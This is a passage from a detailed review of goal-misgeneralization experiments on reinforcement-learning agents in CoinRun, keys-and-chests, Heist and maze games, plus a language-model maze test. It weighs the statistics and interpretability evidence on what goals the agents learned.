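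Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw test shows how to control for the routes. They ran one network on 10,000 levels with normal buzzsaws and 10,000 with invisible ones. Buzzsaws killed the agent in 0.37 percent of levels when they were visible and 32.20 percent when they were invisible. Since nothing else had changed, the difference measures how much the network relied on seeing them. The equivalent test for the coin would measure how much more often one network touches a visible coin than an invisible one.

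Even a clear difference of that kind might not mean that the coin attracts the agent. A coin in the middle of a level is unfamiliar, which might be enough to make the agent jump or hesitate. A detour to the coin would be better evidence of attraction, as would a return to a coin the agent had passed but could still see.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) present an example level in *CoinRun* in which their standard agent jumped over the coin, reached the end wall, which was solid in this test, and stayed there, jumping up and down against it. Lack of memory does not explain the failure to return, because the coin behind the agent was still visible on the screen. The way back was not blocked either, since another agent, trained by a different method, turned around in the same level and collected the coin. The standard agent had nothing more to gain by going right, but any tendency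 it had to seek the coin was still too weak to turn it around. This is a single level, however, and the researchers chose it.

### How well the agent goes right

Armstrong and colleagues also measured how well agents do on the coin test. They trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they used a policy that takes no input from the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The other two agents in the table use ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method developed by Armstrong and colleagues.

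| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over random right-mover |
|---|---|---|
| random right-mover | 55.50% | – |
| standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after a human picked the goal | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The random policy got 94 percent as many coins as the trained agent. The remaining gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points if both policies played 50,000 levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, in which case the coin needn't have attracted it.

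Collecting coins is a poor measure of whether the agent *competently* goes right, so that claim can still hold even though 200 million steps of training gave hardly any advantage over blind movement on this measure. A coin at a random spot may be close to the start, and touching it ends the level, so a clumsy player can succeed before its clumsiness matters. A skilled player may jump over the coin. Suppose that a clumsy policy gets 70 percent of the way through a level on average and touches four out of five coins that it passes, so that it collects about 56 percent of all coins. A skilled policy that gets 98 percent of the way but touches only three out of five collects about 59 percent. These inputs are invented, but they give nearly the observed rates with very different levels of skill.

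The claim of competence therefore depends on how often the agent reaches the end and how often it dies or gets stuck, not on how many coins it collects. Koch and colleagues counted these outcomes separately.

Another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples is harder to explain with "move right" as the goal. The coin lay near some monsters, and the standard agent stayed on the left. Armstrong and colleagues write that it was too afraid to go near them, and apologize for the anthropomorphism. If moving right were its only goal, waiting briefly for a gap might make sense, but staying put would not. The drives account can easily explain this as a push away from monsters outweighing the pull to the right. The no-goal account can explain it just as easily, as a response to an image unlike any in which the network had learned to advance. It could also be a plain loss of skill. One hand-picked level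 isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but it does show that "goes right" at best describes what the agent usually does.

Armstrong and colleagues had an interest in how the standard agent performed, since two of them, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, and they describe ACE as proprietary. ACE looks better the closer the standard agent's score is to the random policy's. Their claim of a more than fourfold improvement is based on how far each agent beat the random policy, which was 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent.

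The comparison was also uneven. The ACE agent explored 50 of the altered levels and then, once a person had picked which of two candidate goals was right, trained for 100,000 steps on such levels. It never received the game's reward there, but the standard agent had no training on them. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for the standard agent is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' study. They add that one of that study's authors confirmed that the baselines differed and found their scoring method reasonable. This is a reason not to treat the 3.63 points as a neutral measure of how capable these agents are, though not a reason to distrust the 59.13 percent itself, which comes from a very large number of levels.

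### Later changes to the game

Some further changes to CoinRun are not informative about goals. In slides for a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues present the effect of changing the image's contrast as an example of lost skill.

The more useful later experiment kept the moved coin and examined when the agent becomes uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard agent hand control to an expert whenever the agent's action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty. The expert was a second network trained on levels with moved coins. Over 1,000 levels, the standard agent rarely handed over control when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and did so most often at the far right wall.

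Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at that point that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the game always ended there in training, so the network never learned what to do at a solid wall with no coin and the game still running. Either way, the result adds to the wall test by showing that the agent moves right firmly while it has room and becomes much less certain once it is blocked.

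They then trained two more policies on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw screen and called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the standard agent's internal representation, from the second-to-last layer. It called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1 percent) than without (13.4 percent). It seemed to rely on ledges instead, where calling the expert was useful because coins often lay on them.

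Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This is a little strong, since a policy may fail to use information that its internal state contains. Hilton and colleagues did find a coin feature in the middle layers of their network, though that was a different network trained on the older version of the game. But if information about the coin is lost before the last layer, the actor can't use it to navigate, and the standard agent's advantage over a blind one must come from its routes. I lean toward that explanation, although Trinh and colleagues tested a different agent from the one in the blind comparison.

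These experiments all make only one or two changes to the game. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) test each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but these are mazes rather than CoinRun levels.

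## Keys that have lost their use: do agents still collect them?

Matthew Barnett proposed the keys and chests game in 2019 to test whether a trained agent would keep pursuing a means that no longer served its end. The agent picks up a key by stepping on it and opens a chest the same way, which uses up one key. Any key opens any chest, and an unopened chest does not block the way.

Barnett expected an agent trained where keys were scarce to learn the goal "collect as many keys as possible". In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent would then spend its time collecting keys and earn almost no reward. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce and continued after the scarcity ended.

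### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues built the game and tested their agent in levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it left the remaining chests alone and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game shows in the top right corner. They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that the agent learned this goal because it comes across keys more often than rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

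The training levels also contained no useless keys. If a level starts with *n* keys and 2*n* chests, there are always *n* more chests than keys, because each opening removes one of each. Every key the agent picked up could therefore still earn a reward. To know when it has enough keys, an agent has to compare the number it holds with the number of chests left, and nothing in training rewarded it for learning to do that.

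Collecting the surplus keys also reduces the discounted return only a little. If a test level has eight keys and four chests, and each of the four extra keys takes 20 steps to collect, the agent opens the last chest 80 steps late and that chest loses about 8 percent of its value. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's average return was much lower on the test levels than in training. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller, so it stays the same if the two numbers are simply swapped between training and test. In that case the delay can't explain the drop, and the agent must often have failed to open chests that it could have opened.

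### Three ways to describe the surplus keys

"Collects as many keys as possible" could mean several things. One is that the agent's goal is to pick up keys. The goal can't be to hold keys, because opening a chest uses one up, and an agent with that goal would avoid chests. Another is that the agent has learned to collect all the keys before going to the chests. This would have worked well in training, where the agent had to go to a chest after picking up the last key to collect its last reward. A third is that the agent moves toward anything on the screen that looks like a key.

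The best evidence for this third description comes from the episodes in which the agent chased its own inventory. An agent pursuing keys as objects in the maze has no reason to walk toward a picture of a key it already has. But the pictures were also on the screen during training whenever the agent held a key, and it still went on to open chests, so they can't always have attracted it equally strongly. One plausible cause of the difference is that the display held more keys in the test. An agent soon uses up its keys when chests are plentiful but accumulates them when chests are rare. If so, reversing the ratio of chests to keys changed both the number of useless keys and the number of key pictures in the corner.

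Another change of environment could help distinguish between the three descriptions. The same trained agent would start a level with several keys in its inventory, and the maze would contain chests but no more keys. The experimenter would then repeat the level with the inventory display in a different corner.

| Description of the agent | Keys held, none in the maze | Same level, display moved to the bottom left |
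|---|---|---|
| picking up keys is its goal | no preference for chests | no change |
| all keys first, then chests | straight to the chests | no change |
| moves toward key-shaped pixels | to the top right | to the bottom left |

The level without keys should not be too strange for the agent, since in training it often held a key with chests around it and no more keys to find. Moving the display is more likely to confuse the agent, which has no memory and may need the display to tell whether it holds a key. If it wandered aimlessly after the move, it might only have lost skill.

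Langosco and colleagues ran neither test. They report a single shift for this agent and don't count how many surplus keys it took or how often it tried to reach the display. Later work on the game, such as the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, changed the training levels. The original recordings could still provide a little evidence. If the agent usually went straight to the remaining chests once the maze had no keys left, that would be evidence against picking up keys being its only goal.

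### Barnett's hand-coded agents

Barnett's proposal included a control that would have made the result easier to interpret. An experimenter would write one program by hand to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open chests as efficiently as possible, then run both on the same test levels as the trained agent. If the agent behaved more like the key-collecting program, that would be good evidence that it had learned the proxy goal.

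The comparison is useful because an agent collects keys and opens chests just by touching them. A key-seeker that holds a key opens any chest on its route, so "sometimes visiting chests" may not reflect any interest in chests. A chest-seeker likewise picks up surplus keys in corridors it has to use. The hand-coded agents would show how many keys and chests to expect by accident, much as the invisible coin does in CoinRun.

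Two programs can represent only two goals, however. An agent that takes all the keys before opening any chests would act like the key-seeker for most of an episode and like the chest-seeker at the end, and an average over the whole episode would hide the change. An agent that follows key-shaped pixels would match the key-seeker almost everywhere. Each of these agents would need its own program, and the test would have to compare the programs at each step. The agents-and-devices calculation could then score each program by the probability it assigns to the trained agent's moves.

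### Heist without locks

A more recent experiment instead made keys useless by removing the locks they open. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* (2026) summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues had adapted. In Heist, the agent tries to reach a gem, which may be behind up to three locks. Each lock has its own key, and the agent needs them in the order blue, green, red. The easiest levels have no keys or locks, so the agent just walks to the gem.

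The agent in the thesis was a network with five convolutional layers, a third of the usual number, which made it easier to study. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and nearly mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks. Each arm held one item (the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem), so the agent could have gone directly to the gem. It took the blue key first about 93 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if it had chosen an arm at random. The thesis also found that the agent had a strong tendency to collect the items in the order blue, green, red, gem when nothing blocked its path.

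This is clearer evidence than the surplus keys in keys and chests, because the blue key has no use in the cross maze, whereas a key in the other game becomes useless only once the agent has enough of them. The cross maze evidence also includes a rate, and randomized placement guards against the result reflecting only a preference for one direction. It is not a full case of goal misgeneralization, though, because an agent that works through the sequence still reaches the gem and loses only a little time.

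In training, a visible blue key was always the right thing to fetch next. The game adds keys in a fixed order, so any level with keys had a blue one, and its lock stood somewhere between the agent and the gem. The agent would therefore have gained nothing by learning to check for a lock.

After the blue key, the agent tends to go on to the green key and the red one, which would not be explained by the blue key being its only goal. A learned order explains this, and so does a set of attractions of different strengths, with blue the strongest and the gem the weakest. These two explanations predict the same behavior when all the items are equally far away. Their predictions would differ if the gem were one step from the agent and the blue key were at the far end of a long corridor. An agent following a strict order would still go to the key first, while one with competing attractions should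 sometimes go to the gem first.

### Switching the target from inside

The thesis next describes attempts to change the agent's choice by altering its activations. Mini and colleagues had found channels that tracked the cheese in their maze network, so the first question was whether a Heist network might have separate channels for each key. The test used one recorded walk through a T-shaped maze, swapping the item at the end of the path at every step and leaving everything else unchanged. The same channels responded to all four items, at different levels. In the third and fourth convolutional layers, a channel's average activation rose and fell along the walk in almost the same way whichever item was there, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931.

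If the rest of the network uses the level of activation to select which item to go for, adding a constant should change the target. The author tested this in the cross maze by adding the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fourth | 0 | blue key first in 93% of trials |
| fourth | +4.8 | green key first in 94% |
| fourth | −5.8 | red key first in 52% |
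| second | +0.30 | red key first in 75% |
| second | +0.40 | gem first in 12% |

The added number carries no information about where the green key is or what it looks like, yet the agent reached the green key about as reliably as it had reached the blue one, so its ability to navigate survived the change. This result fits a network that can find its way to any of several items, with something adjustable determining which, much better than it fits a network that learned only one destination.

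The offset gives only crude control over the agent's target. At extreme values, the agent more often collected nothing, and the author found it hard to predict which value would produce which target. In the later layers, the gem was the hardest target to select. No offset in the fourth layer made it the first choice in more than 3 percent of trials, but one in the first layer did so in 50 percent.

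The proposed explanation is that a positive offset mimics a later stage of the game. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the items, jumping with each one. Raising all the activations might make the agent act as if it already had the blue key and go for the green one. If so, a larger offset in the same layer should send it to the red key and finally the gem. But the red key needed a negative offset, which on this explanation should make the game look less advanced. The author is unsure why and suggests some kind of wraparound.

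### Places to visit

Maps of the activations showed strongly negative values along the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and these values faded to nearly zero around each item once it was gone. In the strongest intervention, the author set the activations to zero in three of the four arms without changing the maze itself, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

When the items were shuffled among the arms, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whether they held the blue key, another key or the gem. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out just one of them lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent.

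The post gives two descriptions of the negative values that are hard to reconcile. In some passages they mark regions the agent should visit, and in others they suppress targets whose turn has not yet come. If they were suppressing a target, removing them should have made that arm more attractive, but the agent avoided it. The experiment therefore supports the first description.

It is more persuasive than the constant offsets, because these activations are regularly zero in normal play. The author also set single spots in a channel to chosen values and found that different values drew the agent to different items, but most of those values lay far outside the normal range. A further check used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If the network had packed a separate signal for each key into shared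 channels, the autoencoders might have separated them. But most of the features they found responded to several items, as the channels had.

The agent's map of places is better understood as part of how the network gets to the blue key than as evidence that the agent never pursued it. An unaltered network has to derive the map from the image, and in the cross maze the map led the agent to the blue key 93 percent of the time, wherever that key was. "Goes for the blue key first" remains a good forecast for new mazes as long as nobody alters the activations.

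A learned order explains more than the other descriptions do. It accounts for the sequence of items, the rise in activation as the agent completes it, and how easily a constant offset moves the agent to a different place in it. The agent has no memory, so it must infer its progress from what is still on the screen. This suggests testing a second shift that alters only the maze, by adding extra locks in a sealed-off corner. The keys and the paths to them would stay the same, but the game would look less advanced. If the overall level of activation helps select the target in normal play, the extra locks should sometimes change which key the agent fetches. If they never did, it would seem more likely that the offsets force the agent's choice than that they show how it normally chooses.

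The author also worries that a constant offset may affect the agent's behavior by a different route from the one the network normally uses. The thesis also covers only one game and one unusually small network, and most of its results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The spatial pattern was present in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed.

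### A language model and a useless key

Useless keys can also attract a system that never learned to collect them in the game it is playing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave grid mazes in text form to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. They did not train it on the mazes. They explained the symbols in a prompt and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

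When there was a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the door was removed but the key remained, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves led toward the key, but fewer than 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and a random wrong move also has a fair chance of going that way.

In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. If it would otherwise have taken each route equally often, that is too often to be chance. Arghal and colleagues also say that the key lowered the model's success rate, from 75.5 percent without it to 71.4 percent, but with only about a hundred runs in each condition, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

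They conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text, and that the instruction in the prompt does not always override this association. The model still mostly took account of the missing door, leaving the key alone in 83 percent of those runs. The Heist agent went for the blue key first in 93 percent of trials without a lock. The rates come from different mazes and measure slightly different things, but the contrast makes sense because the language model's instructions named the goal square as its target, while the Heist agent had only its training, in which every blue key had been worth fetching.

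## What decides between cheese and corner in the maze

The mouse in the cheese maze is the usual example of an agent that learned to go to a place instead of to the object that earned it a reward. Langosco and colleagues report that a mouse trained with the cheese in the top-right corner ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. But Mini and colleagues found that a mouse of this kind reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions.

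The results differ partly because they come from different networks. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, numbered 1 to 15, with the cheese for network *n* on a random free square among the top-right *n* × *n* squares. The mouse that ignored the cheese had trained with it in one fixed spot, while Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5. Alex Turner, who supervised their project, points out in the comments on their first forum post that going to the top-right 5×5 region does not maximize reward in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese there. Network 5 must therefore have learned to respond to cheese at least within that region.

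### 5,239 runs

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and its paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually overlap at first. The *decision square* is the square where they split.

Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept 5,239 runs after discarding mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the region used for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call a maze without a decision square non-distinguishing if the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

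For each run they recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese. In some of the other 28.6 percent of runs, the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The network picks its moves at random according to its action probabilities, so a second run in the same maze might have ended differently.

The 71.4 percent also depends on where the cheese tends to be. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares. The mouse reached it in only 40 percent. In 25×25 mazes with the cheese in that corner, the mouse hardly ever reached it.

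### Three distances

To find out whether features of the maze predict the outcome, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese as

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a measurement of the maze and each *b* is a coefficient fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that measurement is larger. The fitting method penalizes large coefficients, which tends to set the coefficients of uninformative measurements to zero. Mini and colleagues fitted the model on 80 percent of the runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. A useful model has to be right more than 71.4 percent of the time, which is the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

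They tried eleven measurements. Ten were distances between landmarks, either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line, and the eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game's grid. Six beat 71.4 percent on their own, and all six measure how far the cheese is from the decision square or from the top right. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, gave 77.5 percent. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help by itself.

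A model with three of the distances was correct 82.4 percent of the time and made 38 percent fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". All three distances had negative coefficients.

| Distance | Accuracy of the model without it | Networks with a negative coefficient, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% | 13 |
| decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | 13 |
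| decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | 9 |

The last column comes from a smaller check on networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. Mini and colleagues left out networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in networks 3, 11 and 12 and positive in network 14. The check shows that similar training often produces similar tendencies in different networks.

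### Distances that rise and fall together

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. A regression therefore can't easily separate their effects and may even give one of them the wrong sign.

A common measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that can be predicted from the others. In the three-distance model, it is about 4.6 for each distance to the cheese, so the overlap slightly more than doubles the uncertainty of their coefficients. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05, so its effect is much easier to isolate.

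Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, both from Mini's team, describe the checks in more detail in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) and call them non-rigorous. When they fitted all six useful measurements together on 2,000 random splits of the data, only the coefficients for the three distances in the table kept their sign. In a further test on 200 random subsets of the measurements, the coefficients for both distances to the cheese again kept their sign. The coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner changed sign a few times according to this account, but never according to the later paper.

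The accuracies show the same overlap. With only the distance from cheese to corner, the model was right 77.3 percent of the time. Including either distance to the cheese raised this to nearly 82 percent, but including both gained at most another 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. Some distance to the cheese clearly matters, but it is hard to tell from the regression which one.

Peli and Alex also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the corridor to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. This is better evidence than the regression because mistakes after that turn can't affect it, but they can make long trips fail more often even if the mouse sets out for the cheese. For example, if the mouse had a 1 percent chance of going permanently off course at each step, it would complete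 90 percent of 10-step trips but only 74 percent of 30-step trips.

### What the context adds

A rough calculation shows how much taking the distances into account helps. It uses 100 hypothetical mazes with exactly the average results, and assumes that each description of the mouse gives its prediction the same probability in every maze. The log-likelihood is the log probability used earlier, in nats, with its minus sign kept, so a figure closer to zero is better.

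| Description of the mouse | Calculation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| goes to the corner, with 10% errors | 71.4 ln 0.1 + 28.6 ln 0.9 | −167.4 |
| picks a goal by coin flip each time | 100 ln 0.5 | −69.3 |
| goes to the cheese, with 28.6% errors | 71.4 ln 0.714 + 28.6 ln 0.286 | −59.9 |
| depends on the three distances | 82.4 ln 0.824 + 17.6 ln 0.176 | −46.5 |

"Goes to the corner" is by far the worst description of network 5. The context model beats "goes to the cheese, with errors" by 13.3 nats, meaning it gives the observed outcomes about 600,000 times the probability. Predicting the outcomes by coin flip gives a log loss of 69.3 nats. A rule that perfectly predicted where the mouse goes would reduce that to zero, and the three distances reduce it by about a third.

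The assumption of constant confidence is unrealistic, because a logistic regression's confidence varies from maze to maze. If its probabilities are accurate, its true score would be better than −46.5. The table also leaves out the penalty for choosing three measurements out of eleven and fitting four coefficients, which is about 22 nats by a standard approximation. That is more than the gain from 100 mazes but small compared with the roughly 700 nats gained from all 5,239.

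More seriously, the third row spreads the errors evenly over all mazes. A mouse that only wanted cheese might make more errors when the cheese was far away, and the three distances would then predict its errors just as well. The gain in likelihood therefore shows that context matters, but not that the mouse has two goals.

### Could one planner value both places?

The single-goal account can include two destinations if the mouse plans with a fixed value for each and the usual discount of 0.999 per step. Thirty extra steps reduce a destination's value by only 3 percent. If the cheese were worth 10 percent more than the corner, the mouse should accept about 95 extra steps to reach it, and the mazes are at most 25 squares across. Distance would therefore decide many choices only if the two values were almost equal, and there is no obvious reason why training would make them so.

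Such a mouse also wouldn't have to choose, because reaching the corner does not end the episode. It could visit the corner first and then go back for the cheese. Let the cheese be worth 1 and the corner *v*, and let them be *a* and *b* steps from the decision square. The two plans are worth

cheese only: γ^a

corner first, then cheese: vγ^b + γ^(a + 2b)

If the corner and the cheese are each 15 steps away, visiting the corner first delays the cheese by 30 steps, which is worthwhile if the corner's value is more than about 3 percent of the cheese's. A planner that placed more than a slight value on the corner should therefore visit it first in nearly every maze.

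This network could not carry out that plan because it has no memory. The decision square looks the same on the way back from the corner as on the way out, so the mouse would be just as likely to turn toward the corner again. Supposing that the mouse gets a reward for every step it spends in the corner does not help either. Staying forever would then be worth 1,000 times the reward for a single step, so unless that reward was tiny, the mouse should go to the corner and never leave.

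The idea could still hold if the mouse plans as if it could have only the cheese or the corner, not both, or if it misunderstands the game. Peli and Alex suggest a mouse that gains more value each turn the closer it is to the corner, gets a fixed bonus for cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They think this might explain the two best-supported effects but doubt that it would predict the mouse's choices in detail, and they did not fit it to the data.

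A result that Peli and Alex chose not to interpret gives some evidence that the mouse compares two trips. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner raised the model's accuracy from 82.4 to 84.1 percent. They distrusted this measurement because its coefficient was positive here but negative when they used the measurement alone. But in a maze without loops, the number of steps from cheese to corner is *a* + *b*. If *a* stays the same, a larger total means a longer trip to the corner, which should make the cheese more attractive by comparison. A mouse that compares the two trips would therefore produce a positive coefficient.

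Mini and colleagues reported a similar puzzle in their first forum post. The mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner, but they suspected this effect was an artifact. A commenter proposed that the longer walk itself made the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

But comparing trips can't be the whole explanation. In the model with the extra measurement, the straight-line distance from cheese to corner still had a large negative coefficient, even though the model included the lengths of both trips. In one of Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A planner with a fixed value for cheese should be more willing to make the shorter detour. These are two selected mazes, but they agree with the strongest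 effect in the regression.

### The weak evidence for visual closeness

If the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese affected the mouse's choice, that would be especially hard to explain with any planner of this kind, because cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but may still take a long path to reach.

Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but their evidence is thin. Dropping visual distance to the cheese from the regression lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and it did not lower accuracy at all when Peli and Alex repeated the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs. When they edited mazes to change this distance, the results were mixed. In a footnote, they say the main thing Turner would have changed about the first post was presenting this effect as a headline result.

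The case against a simple planner therefore rests mainly on the effect of the distance from cheese to corner.

### Several goals or one that fails at a distance

The three distances would also predict the behavior of a mouse that has cheese as its only goal but often fails to notice it in unfamiliar places. In training, the cheese was always near the corner and usually close to the decision square. If the network got worse at detecting cheese as mazes departed from those conditions, this mouse would miss the cheese in the same mazes as a mouse with a competing goal. The 82.4 percent figure is consistent with both explanations. High predictability is not in itself evidence of several goals either, since Brown and Young predicted 89.73 percent of their agents' preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects from one fixed score per object.

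When the mouse fails to notice the cheese, it often makes its way through the maze toward the top right. The single-goal account must therefore add a fallback that can steer around walls, which is close to a second drive. It then differs from a two-goal account mainly in whether the corner competes with cheese the mouse has noticed or takes over only when the mouse hasn't noticed it.

Evidence from inside the network is mixed. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), another follow-up, found that nearly every layer contained information about whether there was cheese in the maze, even when the mouse was far away from it. The network can therefore probably detect distant cheese, although it may not use all the information it contains. But the 2023 follow-up found that signals marking the way to the cheese in familiar mazes often marked the way to the corner in others, which looks more like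 a single unreliable guide to the cheese.

Blocking the path to the corner would be a more direct test. If the corner competes with the cheese, the mouse should go for distant cheese more often once it can't get to the corner. If the mouse fails to register distant cheese, blocking the corner should make little difference. The block would have to leave the cheese, the path to it and most of the picture unchanged.

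A commenter on Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner's post objected instead that the network might be too weak. The commenter offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would produce a mouse that found the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes. Turner replied that the existing network already got the cheese nearly every time in training, as did one with a quarter as many channels. This makes a lack of capacity unlikely, but a different training method could still lead to a different goal. Neither reported running the experiment.

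The regression also can't show whether the mouse keeps the same goal throughout a maze, because it relates each outcome to a single decision square. In one maze that Mini and colleagues picked out, the mouse went to the corner from a square only three tiles north of the cheese. Peli and Alex tentatively suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves. A planner's preferences should not change just because it has taken a few steps along its planned route.

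### The same maze without walls

All 5,239 runs involve the same change of environment. The cheese moves, but the mouse still starts at the bottom left of a maze of corridors with one piece of cheese in it. The statistics therefore measure how consistently the mouse behaves under that one change.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* also removed all the walls from a 15×15 maze. A mouse with a general goal of reaching the top-right corner should have headed there from anywhere in the empty square. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred that corner only when it was near the edges or other corners. In the middle, its preferred moves had no consistent direction. When the experimenter added cheese in various places, the mouse's moves changed markedly near the cheese but hardly at all farther away.

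The aimless moves in the middle may partly reflect a loss of skill, since the network had trained only in corridors. Loss of skill explains less about the mouse's behavior near the cheese, which still affected its moves in the same unfamiliar surroundings. With the walls removed, "goes for cheese when it is close" still described this network's behavior better than "goes to the corner" did, though the evidence comes from one network and one size of maze.

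## Color or shape: the same agents tested on many pairs of objects

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues had the agent choose between two objects instead of between an object (the cheese) and a place (the corner). They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random spot in each maze so that the mouse could not rely on its position. Then they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. They concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape.

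"Seeks yellow things" is a goal inferred from one pair of objects. An experimenter can easily create a second shift by swapping in other objects and leaving the rest of the maze unchanged. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them this way on many pairs of objects, in over 10 million episodes altogether.

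### A line that was often invisible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the original code and found that the objects were sometimes missing from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent. In a maze of 25×25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, so a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking hid the line about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

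They call the 2022 result relatively weak for this reason, but a rough calculation suggests that it still holds. Suppose a mouse with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and picks one at random if it sees both or neither. With the gem visible in 80 percent of levels and the line in 50 percent, it would reach the gem in 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65 percent of trials. The observed 89 percent is about five standard errors higher.

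### The simplified maze

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller game. Every maze is 5×5 squares, so both shapes show up in the shrunken image. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ends the episode. The new lines and gems come in eight pure colors. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to retrain the agent hundreds of times.

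Each agent played the same 1,000 unfamiliar levels for each pair of objects. Its preference for an object is the share of runs in which it reached that object first. Mean episode length stands in for skill. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random needs about 96. Episode length is an imperfect measure of skill, because some agents averaged only 38 steps even when both objects were invisible. Those agents must have learned some way of searching the maze that does not depend on seeing the goal.

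An agent that heads for only one object will sometimes run into the other on its way. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat 80 percent as a full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share *p* of episodes and for the line in the rest, it should reach the gem first in about 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* of all episodes. A measured preference of 65 percent for the gem then means that the agent headed for it in three out of four episodes.

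### Yellow is red plus green

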